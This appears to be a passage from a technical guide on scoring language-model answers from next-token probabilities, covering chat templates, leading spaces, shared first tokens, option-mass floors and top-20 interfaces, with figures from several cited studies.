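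A template can also rearrange the messages. Guo and colleagues put their forecasting instruction in a system message, which normally gives general instructions before the conversation. Seven of eight templates kept it in a separate block, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's template merged it into the user's message. Comparing system and user instructions on that model would therefore have meant comparing two versions of a user message.

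### Missing spaces

Some templates leave out the space that the model would put before its answer. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template ends right after the marker that closes the user's turn, and falcon-7b-instruct's ends after "Assistant:". On 64 of Guo and colleagues' forecasting prompts, falcon's most probable next token was a space 35 times and a line break 29 times. Mistral's was a space 30 times, an answer letter 30 times and a word of prose four times. Neither model's most probable token was ever the first digit of a permitted number.

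Guo and colleagues then added a single space to the end of each prompt. Mistral's most probable token became a digit on 63 of the 64 prompts, and on 56 of them it was the first digit of a permitted number. Falcon's most probable token was a permitted number on 63 prompts.

The other way to supply the space is to attach it to the option, which makes the option a different token. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423. Which one the model would write depends on the text just before it, which the template sets. Guo and colleagues scored the permitted labels from AlpacaEval's prompt in both spellings. On Qwen3-4B, whose template ends with a line break, the bare labels had an option mass of 1.000 and the labels with a space had about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. On Mistral, the bare labels had 0.000009 and the labels with a space had 0.994. Token numbers copied from one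 model's evaluation script to another's can therefore be wrong if the models' templates end differently, even if the models share a vocabulary.

Accuracy may hardly change when the readout uses the wrong spelling, so an evaluator who looks only at accuracy may miss the error. In another test, Qwen3-4B answered 240 multiple-choice reading questions after its usual line break. The bare letters had nearly all of the probability, and the letters with a space had a median probability of less than one in ten billion. Yet both spellings selected the same answer on 96% of the questions, and accuracy was 72.1% with the bare letters and 69.6% with the spaced ones.

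Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison on three Qwen3 models and also let the models write their answers. The bare-letter readout matched the written letter in all 719 replies that contained one. The two readouts differed on 21 of the 720 items, so the wrong spelling must account for nearly all of those disagreements.

### Options that share a first token

It is tempting to tokenise the options once, on their own, and reuse the numbers for every prompt. On five of the seven models in Guo and colleagues' main comparison, this gave exactly the same option mass as tokenising them after the prompt. Mistral and Phi-3 were the exceptions. Their tokenizers are of a type called SentencePiece, which marks the beginning of a word with a symbol that stands for the space before it. Given a number on its own, such a tokenizer adds the symbol:

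`· | 1 | 0`

`· | 9 | 0`

All five forecasts then begin with the same token, a space, so a first-token readout measures the probability of that space. Guo and colleagues report two misleading results, one in each direction, and each is a median over 16 items.

| Model and prompt | Option mass, options encoded alone | Option mass, options encoded after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no prefill | 0.4545 | 0.0000039 |
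| Phi-3, with prefill | 0.000000013 | 0.9331 |

An evaluator who relied on the shortcut would have accepted Mistral's broken prompt and rejected Phi-3's working one. Mistral's 0.4545 is the probability of the space symbol, not of the permitted numbers, which in context had a probability of about 4 in a million. Phi-3's prefill already ended in a space, so the readout measured the probability of a second space, which was about 1 in 100 million. Yet its most probable token was the first digit of a permitted number on all 16 items.

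Skipping the shared symbol and comparing the tokens after it doesn't solve the problem, because those probabilities describe what the model would write if it had already written the symbol. Measured this way, the options had a probability of 0.99 on Mistral and 0.04 on Phi-3, nearly the opposite of the correct values. The Mistral figure still helps explain what went wrong. The model put a little under half its probability on a space, and after a space it nearly always continued with the first digit of a permitted number. This suggests that the forecast often came one token after the position the readout measured.

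Tokenising in context is not always enough. Phi-3's prompt without a prefill ends in a line break, and after a line break its tokenizer inserts the symbol even when it is given the whole string. The five forecasts then share a first token although the evaluator has encoded them correctly, and only step 5 catches the problem. With a prefill that ended in a space, the forecasts had different first tokens again.

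The spelling of the options also doesn't reliably show whether they share a first token. Guo and colleagues tokenised three option sets, each option preceded by a space, with eleven models' tokenizers. "Yes" and "no" always had different first tokens, while "(A)" and "(B)" always had the same one. The numbers 1 to 5 shared a first token on seven models but not on GPT-2 and three of Google's Flan models, whose vocabularies have single tokens for a space plus a digit, such as `·1`. Without the space, "(A" and "(B" are different single tokens on the Qwen3 models and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

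An attempted repair can make all the answer options start with the same token. G-Eval is a 2023 method in which a model rates summaries of news articles, and its prompt for coherence ends with "Coherence:" and no space. On Qwen3-4B, the ratings 1 to 5 had an option mass of only 0.000013 after this prompt. Guo and colleagues put a space in front of each rating, which raised the option mass to 0.994. But on all seven models, all five ratings then began with the space token, so they had equal first-token probabilities for any given summary. The expected rating would therefore always be 3 and could not distinguish good summaries from bad ones, despite the high option mass.

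The same mistake can produce probability totals above 1. In one test with a shared first token, adding up the five options' probabilities gave 4.985, while counting each distinct token once gave 0.997. A total of 4.985 is obviously wrong, but if two options share a token with a probability of 0.4, the sum is 0.8, which looks plausible.

A sound way to repair G-Eval is to put the space in the prompt and score each rating in full. Reading the correct tokens makes the score interpretable, but not necessarily more accurate. Guo and colleagues compared this repair with the original readout on four rating criteria and seven models. The correlation with human ratings rose in 19 of the 28 combinations, by up to 0.22, and fell in nine, by up to 0.08. The bootstrap interval excluded zero in half of all combinations. The original readout had ranked summaries with some success, with correlations of up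 to 0.63, even though the most probable token was not a permitted rating in any of the 44,800 rows.

### The space before the answer letter

In the faults so far, the prompt and the scored token do not fit together. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared two readouts in which they do fit, at least as text. One prompt ends with "Answer:" and the readout scores the letter with its space. The other ends with "Answer: " and the readout scores the bare letter:

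`Answer | : | ·D`

`Answer | : | · | D`

Both spell "Answer: D", and published evaluations use both. Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation library, varies by dataset. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested 15 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on the 14,042 questions of MMLU without solved examples. For chat models, they prefilled the start of the assistant's reply with "Answer:".

Besides accuracy, they measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted the answers into ten bins by renormalised probability and computed the expected calibration error:

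$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the number of questions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in the bin. A bin where the model is 80% confident on average and right 70% of the time contributes a gap of 10 points, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. The table gives results in percent for six of the models.

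| Model | Accuracy, space in prompt | Accuracy, space with letter | ECE, space in prompt | ECE, space with letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |

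All 15 models scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token than when it was in the prompt, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. The gains on MMLU were small, from 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, but they were enough for Qwen 2.5 72B to replace Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in first place. Calibration improved for 12 models and got slightly worse for three, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

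The paper's headline figure, a difference of up to 11%, comes from one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, which gained 11.7 points on one of five further datasets. The text reports this gain on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but the matching rise in the full results, from 63.3% to 75.0%, is on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The difference is typically only a point or two, but can occasionally be much larger.

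The gain persisted when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues included five solved examples, reordered the options, or used five other languages. Across those languages, it ranged from 2.3 points in German to 4.3 in Chinese. When the model reasoned in writing first, the gain shrank to half a point and was no longer significant. All of these tests used Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest gain on MMLU, so they may overstate how robust the effect is on other models.

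The likely explanation is that the tokenizer normally joins the space to the letter. In the training text, the colon in "Answer: D" was followed by the token `·D`, and a separate space token followed by a letter was rare. Step 4 of the check detects this problem because adding "D" to "Answer: " changes the prompt's last token from a lone space to `·D`.

Some tokenizers treat numbers differently. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues labelled the options 1 to 4, Llama 3.1 8B scored exactly 62.21% with both readouts, because its tokenizer keeps the space separate from the digit in either case. This is also why Guo and colleagues could end their prefill, "Out of 100 such readers, about ", with a space. The same prefill would fail step 4 on GPT-2, where a space and a digit can form one token.

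Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend attaching the space to the letter and comparing models only in that configuration. The best reason to do this is that the tokenizer itself divides the text that way. It also raises accuracy, but that is a weaker reason, because evaluators shouldn't choose a tokenization for its score any more than they should choose a prefill for its score. The recommendation applies when the answer follows a colon. When the answer starts a reply after a line break, the bare letter is usually the right token, as it was for Qwen3-4B.

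### Answers of several tokens

If one permitted answer is the beginning of another, multiplying token probabilities gives the wrong comparison. In an invented example, the permitted answers are the numbers from 1 to 30, and the tokenizer splits numbers into digits. The model writes "1" with probability 0.50. It then stops with probability 0.20 or writes "7" with probability 0.60.

Plain full-sequence scoring gives 0.50 to the answer 1 and $0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.30$ to the answer 17, so 1 wins, because its 0.50 includes the replies that go on to become 17. The stopping probability in the formula from *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* corrects this. If the model stops after "17" with probability 0.95, then for this spelling:

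$$P(1) = p(1 \mid x)\; p(\text{stop} \mid x, 1) = 0.50 \times 0.20 = 0.10$$

$$P(17) = p(1 \mid x)\; p(7 \mid x, 1)\; p(\text{stop} \mid x, 1, 7) = 0.50 \times 0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.285$$

Now 17 wins, as it would if the evaluator let the model write its answer many times and counted.

The evaluator has to decide which tokens count as stopping. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* adds up the probabilities of the end-of-text token, any end-of-turn markers in the vocabulary, and a single or double line break. Line breaks have to be included for base models, which finish an answer by starting a new line. For a chat model, a line break may only be a pause before an explanation, so counting it as a stop can overstate the model's compliance. The paper did not run a version without line breaks to measure this effect.

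This rule can also be too strict. In those experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct failed because of it after the prefill "Answer: ". For numbers from 1 to 5, the model put 0.797 of its probability on "3" as the first digit, but it almost never stopped directly afterwards. Under this rule, a full stop after the number would disqualify an answer.

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) describes a looser alternative. In that study, 11 open models read interview transcripts and estimated each participant's total score on a depression questionnaire, from 0 to 24. The intended rule multiplies each number's probability by the probability that the next token is not a digit, so "3." and "3 points" would both count as 3, but "1" followed by "2" would not count as 1. This rule suits a readout that needs only the number, while the stricter rule is better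 for testing whether the model follows an instruction to write a number and nothing else.

Lin's code mistakenly applied the stopping probability only to numbers whose tokens begin a longer permitted number. Lin rescored 25 participants with four of the models, using both the faulty and the corrected rule. The estimated totals changed by at most 0.008 points, and no screening decision changed. Rerunning the same prompts in different batches changed the totals by up to 0.68 points and changed one decision in 500. The stopping probability is therefore essential when one permitted answer is the start of another, but it makes little difference otherwise, provided the model rarely writes numbers outside the permitted range.

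### Adding up spellings

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* and Lin both add the probabilities of each answer with and without a leading space, but neither covers every possible spelling. A model can also write 17 as "1" followed by "7", even if its vocabulary has a single token for the number, so the sum is a lower bound on the probability that the model writes the answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* did not measure how much the omitted spellings would add.

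Summing the probabilities of an answer's different spellings can change which answer wins. In Lin's example, one option has two spellings with a probability of 0.25 each, and another has a single spelling with 0.40. The sum favours the first option, 0.50 to 0.40. Greedy generation, which always takes the most probable token, would produce the second. Both results are valid. If the model samples its replies without adjusting the probabilities, the first option will appear more often. If the evaluation is used to support claims about a product that generates greedily, the readout should use the single most probable spelling rather than the sum.

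Some spellings of an option produce the same tokens. On Phi-3, AlpacaEval's labels had an option mass of 0.94021 both with and without a leading space, presumably because the tokenizer produced the same tokens for both. Adding the two masses would give 1.88, but a probability can't exceed 1. The code should therefore collect each option's token sequences and remove duplicates before adding their probabilities.

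The list of spellings also has to include the same variants for each option. If it contains "yes", "Yes" and "YES" but only "no", the readout favours yes. Lower-case letters are especially risky for lettered options because "a" is a common word and "b" is not. Including both would count the start of an ordinary sentence beginning with "a" as support for option A.

Even if the answer tokens are right, the code that adds up their probabilities may have a bug. Running the code on a second machine will not reveal a logic error, because the same error will occur there. For this reason, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* recommends sampling replies in at least one condition for every model and comparing the counts with the computed probabilities, although it did so for only one of its own models.

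## Setting a minimum probability for the permitted answers

Once the readout looks up the right tokens, an evaluator has to decide how much total probability those tokens need before a score counts. This minimum, called a floor, has to apply to option mass (the total before renormalisation), because renormalised probabilities always add up to one, even when the model gave the permitted answers little probability.

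### Calculating option mass

Let $c$ be the rendered prompt with any prefill, $\mathcal{O}$ the option set, and $t_1(o \mid c)$ the first token of option $o$ when the evaluator tokenises it after $c$. Guo and colleagues define option mass as

$$\mu(c) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \{t_1(o \mid c)\,:\; o \in \mathcal{O}\}} p(t \mid c)$$

The sum counts each first token once, even if two options begin with it. If the readout accepts several spellings of an option, the sum should include the first token of every spelling.

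Option mass is an upper limit on the probability that the model writes one of the options in full, as long as no option is the beginning of another. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* uses a stricter total that also accounts for the probability that the model stops after the number.

The valid-first-token rate depends only on whether the most probable token for each item is a permitted answer. It can disagree with the option mass in either direction. If five options have a probability of 0.12 each and "The" has 0.40, the option mass is 0.60 but the item fails the first-token check. If "A" has 0.20, the other options have probabilities near zero, and no other token exceeds 0.15, the item passes with an option mass of about 0.20.

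A high enough option mass does guarantee a pass. With $K$ distinct first tokens, the most probable option has at least $\mu/K$, and no token outside the set can have more than $1-\mu$. A permitted answer must therefore come first whenever

$$\mu > \frac{K}{K+1}$$

For two options this is 0.67, and for four it is 0.80. There is no guarantee in the other direction.

The two measures usually agree because option mass tends to be close to zero or one. Guo and colleagues compared the first-token check with a 0.5 floor on option mass for 1,024 forecasting prompts. The verdicts differed on 13, all from SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct and falcon-7b-instruct. After a prefill, falcon's most probable token was a permitted forecast on all 64 prompts, giving it a valid-first-token rate of 100%. But that token's probability was 12% to 31%, and about 47% of the probability was outside the option set.

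### Which figures to report

An evaluator should report the median and minimum option mass and the share of items below the floor. Guo and colleagues give all three for their forecasting prompt. The table shows five of their seven models, with 64 items each and a floor of 0.5.

| Model | Median, no prefill | Items below floor, no prefill | Median, prefilled | Minimum, prefilled | Items below floor, prefilled |
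|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | $2.7 \times 10^{-15}$ | 64 | 0.9994 | 0.177 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 64 | 0.99999 | 0.9997 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 64 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 7 |
| Falcon-7b | 0.0001 | 64 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.390 | 50 | 0.888 | 0.805 | 0 |

After the prefill, Mistral has a much higher median probability on the permitted answers than Falcon, but it also has more items below the floor. On its worst item, the permitted answers have only 0.2% of the probability. Falcon gives the permitted answers a mediocre share on nearly all items, whereas Mistral gives them a very high share on most items and almost none on a few. An evaluator would deal with these problems differently, and the median alone doesn't distinguish them.

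The figures need to be separate for each model and condition. Pooling Qwen3-14B's prompts with and without the prefill would show half of them below the floor, which is true of neither condition. Lin, in the study of depression ratings, reports median option mass for each combination of model and task wording. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) finds significantly more probability on the relevant tokens in chat models than in their base versions, with two exceptions on one dataset. A floor that excludes little of a chat model's data may therefore exclude much of its base model's data.

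If the items fall into categories, such as ordinary and sensitive questions, evaluators should also report the share below the floor for each category. The overall share can be low even when most items in one category are below the floor.

### Thresholds in published work

Few papers state a floor, and those that do use very different values.

Guo and colleagues set the minimum at 0.5 and apply it to the median, across items, of the total probability on the permitted answers. When the median is below 0.5, most of the next-token probability falls outside the permitted answers on at least half the items. They treat a median this low as a warning about the whole run, not as a rule for deleting items.

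*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* sets two minimums, both on its stricter total. The lower is 0.0001. The paper argues that renormalising a total below this divides one near-zero number by another and gives a meaningless result. It fixed this minimum in advance, which removed 1,247 of 12,325 rows (10.1%). The higher minimum is 0.10, and the paper applies it whenever it analyses a model's own distribution, meaning the one before any change to the sampling settings. Below 0.10, the distribution over numbers would describe only a small minority of what the model does.

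Training gives a model little incentive to get the ratios between very small probabilities right, which is a better reason to distrust them than numerical error. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues note in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) that language models are generally not well calibrated on very improbable tokens. Software that works with log-probabilities can compare $10^{-12}$ with $3 \times 10^{-12}$ about as precisely as 0.1 with 0.3, and some scores still rank answers correctly when the permitted answers have very little total probability.

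The exact value of the higher floor made little difference. When the range was 1 to 30, the lowest total probability among the chat-model conditions that passed was 0.211, so any floor between 0.10 and 0.21 would have kept the same conditions. An evaluator can look for a similar gap in a small trial and set the floor inside it.

These minimums aren't interchangeable. If the model puts a full stop after the number, the stricter total can fall close to zero while option mass stays close to one.

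Lin took a third approach and kept the option mass as a measure of how well each model followed the format. Lin permitted the exclusion of only three participants, whose interviewer transcripts were empty, and so excluded no ratings for low option mass.

### What the missing probability could change

Simple arithmetic shows how much a floor protects a result. Suppose there are two options, the option mass is $m$, and A has a renormalised probability of $p$. The model then opens with A with probability $mp$, with B with probability $m(1-p)$, and with something else with probability $1-m$. The replies that open with something else might all end up choosing A, or none of them might. The share of replies that choose A, $s_A$, therefore lies in the range

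$$mp \;\le\; s_A \;\le\; mp + (1-m)$$

The range is always $1-m$ wide, whatever the value of $p$.

| Option mass | Renormalised probability of A | Lowest share for A | Highest share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The first row is the water-and-oil example, where the 75% in the results file is compatible with almost any behaviour. At an option mass of 0.60, a model that scores 80% could be choosing A slightly less than half the time. At 0.95, the score is accurate to within a few points.

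The range depends on some assumptions:

- A reply that opens with the token "A" really does choose option A. If the token is sometimes an article, the true share can fall outside the range.
- The options have distinct first tokens, and each first token leads to its own option.
- The claim is about replies sampled from the model's unadjusted probabilities. A product that always takes the most probable token gives one reply to a given prompt, so the share is either zero or one.

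Even if some of the other replies choose neither option, as refusals do, the range still contains both A's share of all replies and its share of the replies that choose A or B. The range accounts only for the probability that the readout ignored, so a different wording or option order could move the answer outside it.

To bound a survey percentage, an evaluator can average the lower limits and the upper limits separately over all items. The gap between these averages is one minus the mean option mass, so a mean of 0.90 leaves 10 percentage points of uncertainty. The mean is therefore worth reporting, even though it describes a typical item poorly. The limits assume the worst case, and reading some free answers can narrow them.

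*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), a theoretical paper on recovering hidden states from indirect probabilities, similarly treats probability that an interface did not return as missing information and puts phrases that express none of the listed states in a separate category.

Often the evaluator only needs to know which option would win. A is certain to win if its lead over B is larger than all the remaining probability:

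$$mp - m(1-p) > 1-m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m > \frac{1}{2p}$$

When $p$ is 0.80, this requires an option mass above 0.625. The option mass must exceed 0.83 when $p$ is 0.60, and 0.98 when $p$ is 0.51. At an option mass of exactly 0.5, no answer is guaranteed, even if A has all of it. A floor of 0.5 is therefore good for detecting a broken readout, but too low to guarantee individual answers.

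With more than two options, the condition is $m > 1/(1+g)$, where $g$ is the gap between the two highest renormalised probabilities. Wiegreffe and colleagues introduced an equivalent condition to test whether synonyms could have changed a model's answer. In their example, the permitted answers "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" would reach only 0.45.

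Results for the base model OPT 30B on MMLU show why a single floor can mislead. Without solved examples in the prompt, the model put an average of 81% of its probability on the four answer letters. Yet the top letter's lead over the second was larger than the probability outside the four letters on only 3.7% of the questions. With one solved example, the average rose to 97.9%, and the lead was large enough on 78% of the questions. On the other 22%, the top two letters were so close that even a small remainder could have reversed them.

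The floor should therefore depend on the claim. To report an item's probability to within five points, an evaluator needs an option mass of at least 0.95. For reporting which option is most probable, applying the condition to each item is better than using one floor for all items. A floor of 0.10 suits a narrower claim, such as which numbers are most probable when a model gives a number.

### When an interface returns only the top 20 tokens

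Many interfaces return only the most probable tokens, often 20 of them, so an option can be missing from the list. Its probability still can't be higher than that of the last token on the list, and all the missing options together can't have more than the probability that the list leaves over. If the listed options add up to $M$, the whole list adds up to $S$, the smallest listed probability is $q$, and $k$ distinct first tokens are missing, then

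$$M \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; M + \min(kq,\; 1-S)$$

In code, with `top` as a dictionary of returned tokens and their probabilities and `options` as the set of distinct first tokens:

```python
def option_mass_limits(top, options):
    seen = sum(top[t] for t in options if t in top)
    missing = sum(t not in top for t in options)
    rest = max(0.0, 1 - sum(top.values()))
    return seen, seen + min(missing * min(top.values()), rest)
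```

Suppose a question has four options and the smallest probability on the list is 0.002, so any missing option has a probability of at most 0.002. In the first case, A has 0.60, B has 0.25, C and D are missing, and the list adds up to 0.98. The option mass is then between 0.850 and 0.854, which is precise enough for any practical purpose. In the second case, A has 0.004, the other three are missing, and the list adds up to 0.97. The option mass is then between 0.004 and 0.010, so the item fails any reasonable floor.

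The evaluator still has to give the missing options some value before renormalising. The simplest choice is zero, as in the method for reading research scores from ChatGPT. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) instead gives each missing option the lower of the smallest probability on the list and the total leftover probability, or $\min(q, 1-S)$ in the notation above. Later work calls this a capped residual-mass approximation.

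Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) used the same approximation in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They used models to simulate how people in 59 countries would answer World Values Survey questions, and read the top 20 tokens for each question.

The approximation gives each missing option the highest probability it could have, which makes the distribution flatter than the model's own. In the first case above, the effect is negligible, with A getting 70.3% instead of the 70.6% it would get if the missing options counted as zero. In the second case, A gets 40% and each of the others 20%, although A could have nearly all of the option mass. Counting the missing options as zero would give A 100%.

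If none of the options is on the list, the approximation gives them all the same value, and renormalising makes them equally likely. A model about to refuse a survey question would then appear evenly divided on it. This could distort a comparison with human opinion, since the public is often divided too. The approximation also caps each option separately, so three missing options can together receive more probability than remains outside the list.

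These distortions are large only when the listed options have little probability, so checking the option mass first will catch most of them. If a conclusion changes depending on whether zero or the cap is used, the list is too short to support that conclusion.

Another solution is to record the leftover probability separately. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) has models express uncertainty as numbers from 0 to 100. It adds up the probabilities of the numbers among the top 20 tokens and puts everything else in a category labelled −1. That category includes any numbers outside the top 20, so it slightly overstates how often the model fails to give a number.

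*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) multiplies each of the top five tokens by its probability and adds up the results. This method failed on the smaller open models because some of their top five tokens weren't numbers. The printed formula also doesn't divide by the total probability of the five tokens. If a model put 0.9 on "80" and the remaining 0.1 was outside the top five, the estimate would be 72 instead of 80.

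### Why high option mass is not enough

Researchers first studied low option mass as a possible cause of low test scores. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different strings can express the same answer and compete for a limited amount of probability. If "computer" is the permitted answer, a model that puts some probability on "PC" has less left for "computer", and a wrong option can win. Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that compares each option's probability after the question with its probability in a neutral context:

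$$\text{score}(o) = \frac{P(o \mid \text{question})}{P(o \mid \text{neutral context})}$$

This favours options that the question has made more likely over those that are common anyway.

If this competition were the main problem, moving probability onto the permitted answers should have raised accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on six models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. One format included only the question in the prompt and scored the full text of each answer. Another listed the answers with letters in the prompt and scored the letters. The table gives their MMLU results, in percent, with one solved example in the prompt.

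| Model | Average mass, question only | Accuracy, question only | Average mass, lettered answers | Accuracy, lettered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2.5 | 33.9 | 97.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3 curie | 2.6 | 34.2 | 98.5 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.4 | 38.5 | 98.7 | 41.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 3.4 | 34.2 | 99.4 | 54.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.9 | 47.5 | 99.9 | 65.3 |

Listing the answers in the prompt raised their total probability to nearly 100% for every model. Accuracy rose sharply for the instruction-tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. But the base models, OPT 30B and curie, produced answer letters without being able to choose the right one, and their accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing.

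Another experiment explains the difference. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed the models the answers without the question, and the average probability mass on the permitted answers rose from 0% to 67% on MMLU. Adding the question raised the mass by only about 3 more points, but accuracy by about 12. Most of the mass therefore came from seeing which answers were available, and the question mainly affected how the models divided that mass among the answers.

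The correction for competing strings had mixed effects. With only the question in the prompt, it raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 42.0% to 62.4%. With lettered answers on MMLU, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 65.3% to 52.9%. The corrected scores aren't probabilities and can exceed one, so an evaluator has to measure the total probability of the permitted answers before applying the correction.

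All of these models are from 2023 or earlier, and recent chat models are much better at choosing between lettered options. Strings with the same meaning, such as "yes" and "Yes" or "agree" and "I agree", still compete for probability when the options are words, but using letters largely avoids this problem.

A high total probability on the permitted answers can still hide a failure in newer models. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* asked the chat version of gemma-3-4b for a random integer between 1 and 30, with the prefill "Answer: ". The model put a probability of 1.000 on 17, which would pass any minimum, but it hadn't followed the instruction to choose randomly. Similarly, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* found that GPT-4o put all of its probability, to two decimal places, on the relevant words in one dataset, but the paper concludes that models' probabilities don't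 match the numbers in the text. The total can also be high because options share a first token, in which case the readout can't separate them.

### Items below the floor

An evaluator can repair the readout, exclude the items that fail, or report them separately. Repair should come first because many failures result from a missing space or prefill. The evaluator then has to use the repaired prompt for every item. Rerunning only the failures would mix results from two prompts, and the items given the second prompt would not be a random sample.

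An option mass of exactly zero is especially suspect because it may be a computing error. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, three Gemma 3 models run on a Mac with one number format gave valid numbers a total probability of zero at every range and setting. The paper didn't find the cause and used results from a second machine with a different format. One of the three was the chat version of gemma-3-4b, the model that put all its probability on 17.

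Analysis code can also drop missing values without anyone deciding to exclude them. In Lin's study, two outputs from one model contained no finite probabilities, and the code left that model out when it calculated a median. After Lin regenerated the outputs, a prediction that had appeared to succeed no longer succeeded. The code should therefore count missing values separately from low ones.

Excluding the remaining failures is harmless only if they resemble the items that are kept. Refusals don't, because they cluster on sensitive items. In a hypothetical test, an evaluator asks a model whether it would help with (A) or decline (B) each of 100 requests. On 30 of the more severe requests, the model is about to write "I can't help with that", and the total probability of A and B is below the minimum.

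| Type of request | Requests | Above the floor | Chose A (help) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| Severe | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 60 |

After excluding the 30 failures, the evaluator reports that the model would help with 60 of 70 requests, or 86%. But "I can't help with that" means the same as B, so the model would help with 60 of 100. A second model that makes the same decisions but always answers with a letter would lose no items and score 60%. The 26-point difference comes entirely from how the two models word a refusal.

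Weighting the categories by their original size reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The model chose to help with 90% of the mild requests and 60% of the severe ones that remained, so the weighted figure is $0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 78\%$. This assumes the excluded severe requests resemble the 10 that remained. But the model would help with only 6 of the 40 severe requests, or 15%.

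If we compare only the 70 requests that both models passed, each scores 86%. That comparison is fair, but it leaves out three-quarters of the severe requests, which the evaluator probably cares about most.

Lin's data show the same kind of bias, although Lin excluded participants for a different reason. In one analysis, Lin excluded participants on whom fewer than 80% of the depression raters agreed. Accuracy rose from 78% to 86%, but most of the apparent gain came from removing difficult cases. Lin kept 24 of the 45 participants who screened positive for depression and 82 of the 104 who screened negative, so the share of positive cases fell from 30% to 23%. An estimate of how common depression was, based on the remaining participants, would have been too low.

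It is safer to keep the failures in the denominator and report them as a separate result. In the example, the model chose to help with 60 requests and to decline 10, and it gave no valid readout for the other 30, all of which were severe. Without any assumption about those 30, the share of requests it would help with is between 60% and 90%. If reading the replies shows that all 30 are refusals, the share is 60%.

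An evaluator who does exclude items should set the minimum probability before seeing the results, then repeat the analysis with a lower and a higher minimum. If the conclusion changes, the report should give all three results.

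## When the model is answering a different question

The permitted answers can have almost no probability even when the template is correct and the readout looks up the right tokens, because the model is responding to something else in the prompt. Guo and colleagues followed one such case from the first warning sign to the outcome the score was meant to predict.

In their task, a model reads a passage from a school reading test and writes a note of at most 32 words without seeing the question. The same model answers a multiple-choice question using only the note, then forecasts whether that answer will be correct. The forecasting prompt shows the note, then the quoted reading question with its lettered options and its instruction to answer with a letter, and ends by requesting one of the five permitted numbers.

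The prompt introduces the reading question as one that a future reader will be asked, so most people would take the instruction about letters as addressed to that reader. But both instructions are in the same user message, and the one about letters comes first.

The scorer renormalises the probabilities of the five numbers and takes their weighted average as the forecast:

$$\text{forecast} = \frac{\sum_o (o/100)\,P(o)}{\sum_o P(o)}$$

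If 50 has 20% of the renormalised probability and 70 has 80%, the forecast is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.66$. The formula gives a number between 0.1 and 0.9 for every passage, whatever the model was about to write.

### Finding the question that the model answered

The first warning was a very low option mass. On 64 reading questions with the same note, the median option mass was between $2.7 \times 10^{-15}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Nearly all the probability was therefore on tokens other than the answer options, but option mass does not identify which ones.

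The most probable token in the whole vocabulary was more informative. It was one of the letters A to D on 95% to 98% of the questions. The models could have been copying a letter from the note, so Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 60 notes that stated the answer and 60 about an unrelated passage. A letter was the most probable token on 58 of the 60 prompts with unrelated notes, which rules out copying as the main cause.

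Even when a model's most probable token is an answer letter, the model may not be choosing that answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's most probable token was "A" on 49 of the 64 prompts, but it went on to write things like "A clever question!" Finding out what a token means requires letting the model continue. The three Qwen3 models answered the reading question first on 62 or 63 of the 64 prompts, and nearly always gave a forecast straight afterwards. They were doing both tasks in the order the prompt gave them, and the scorer read the forecast too early.

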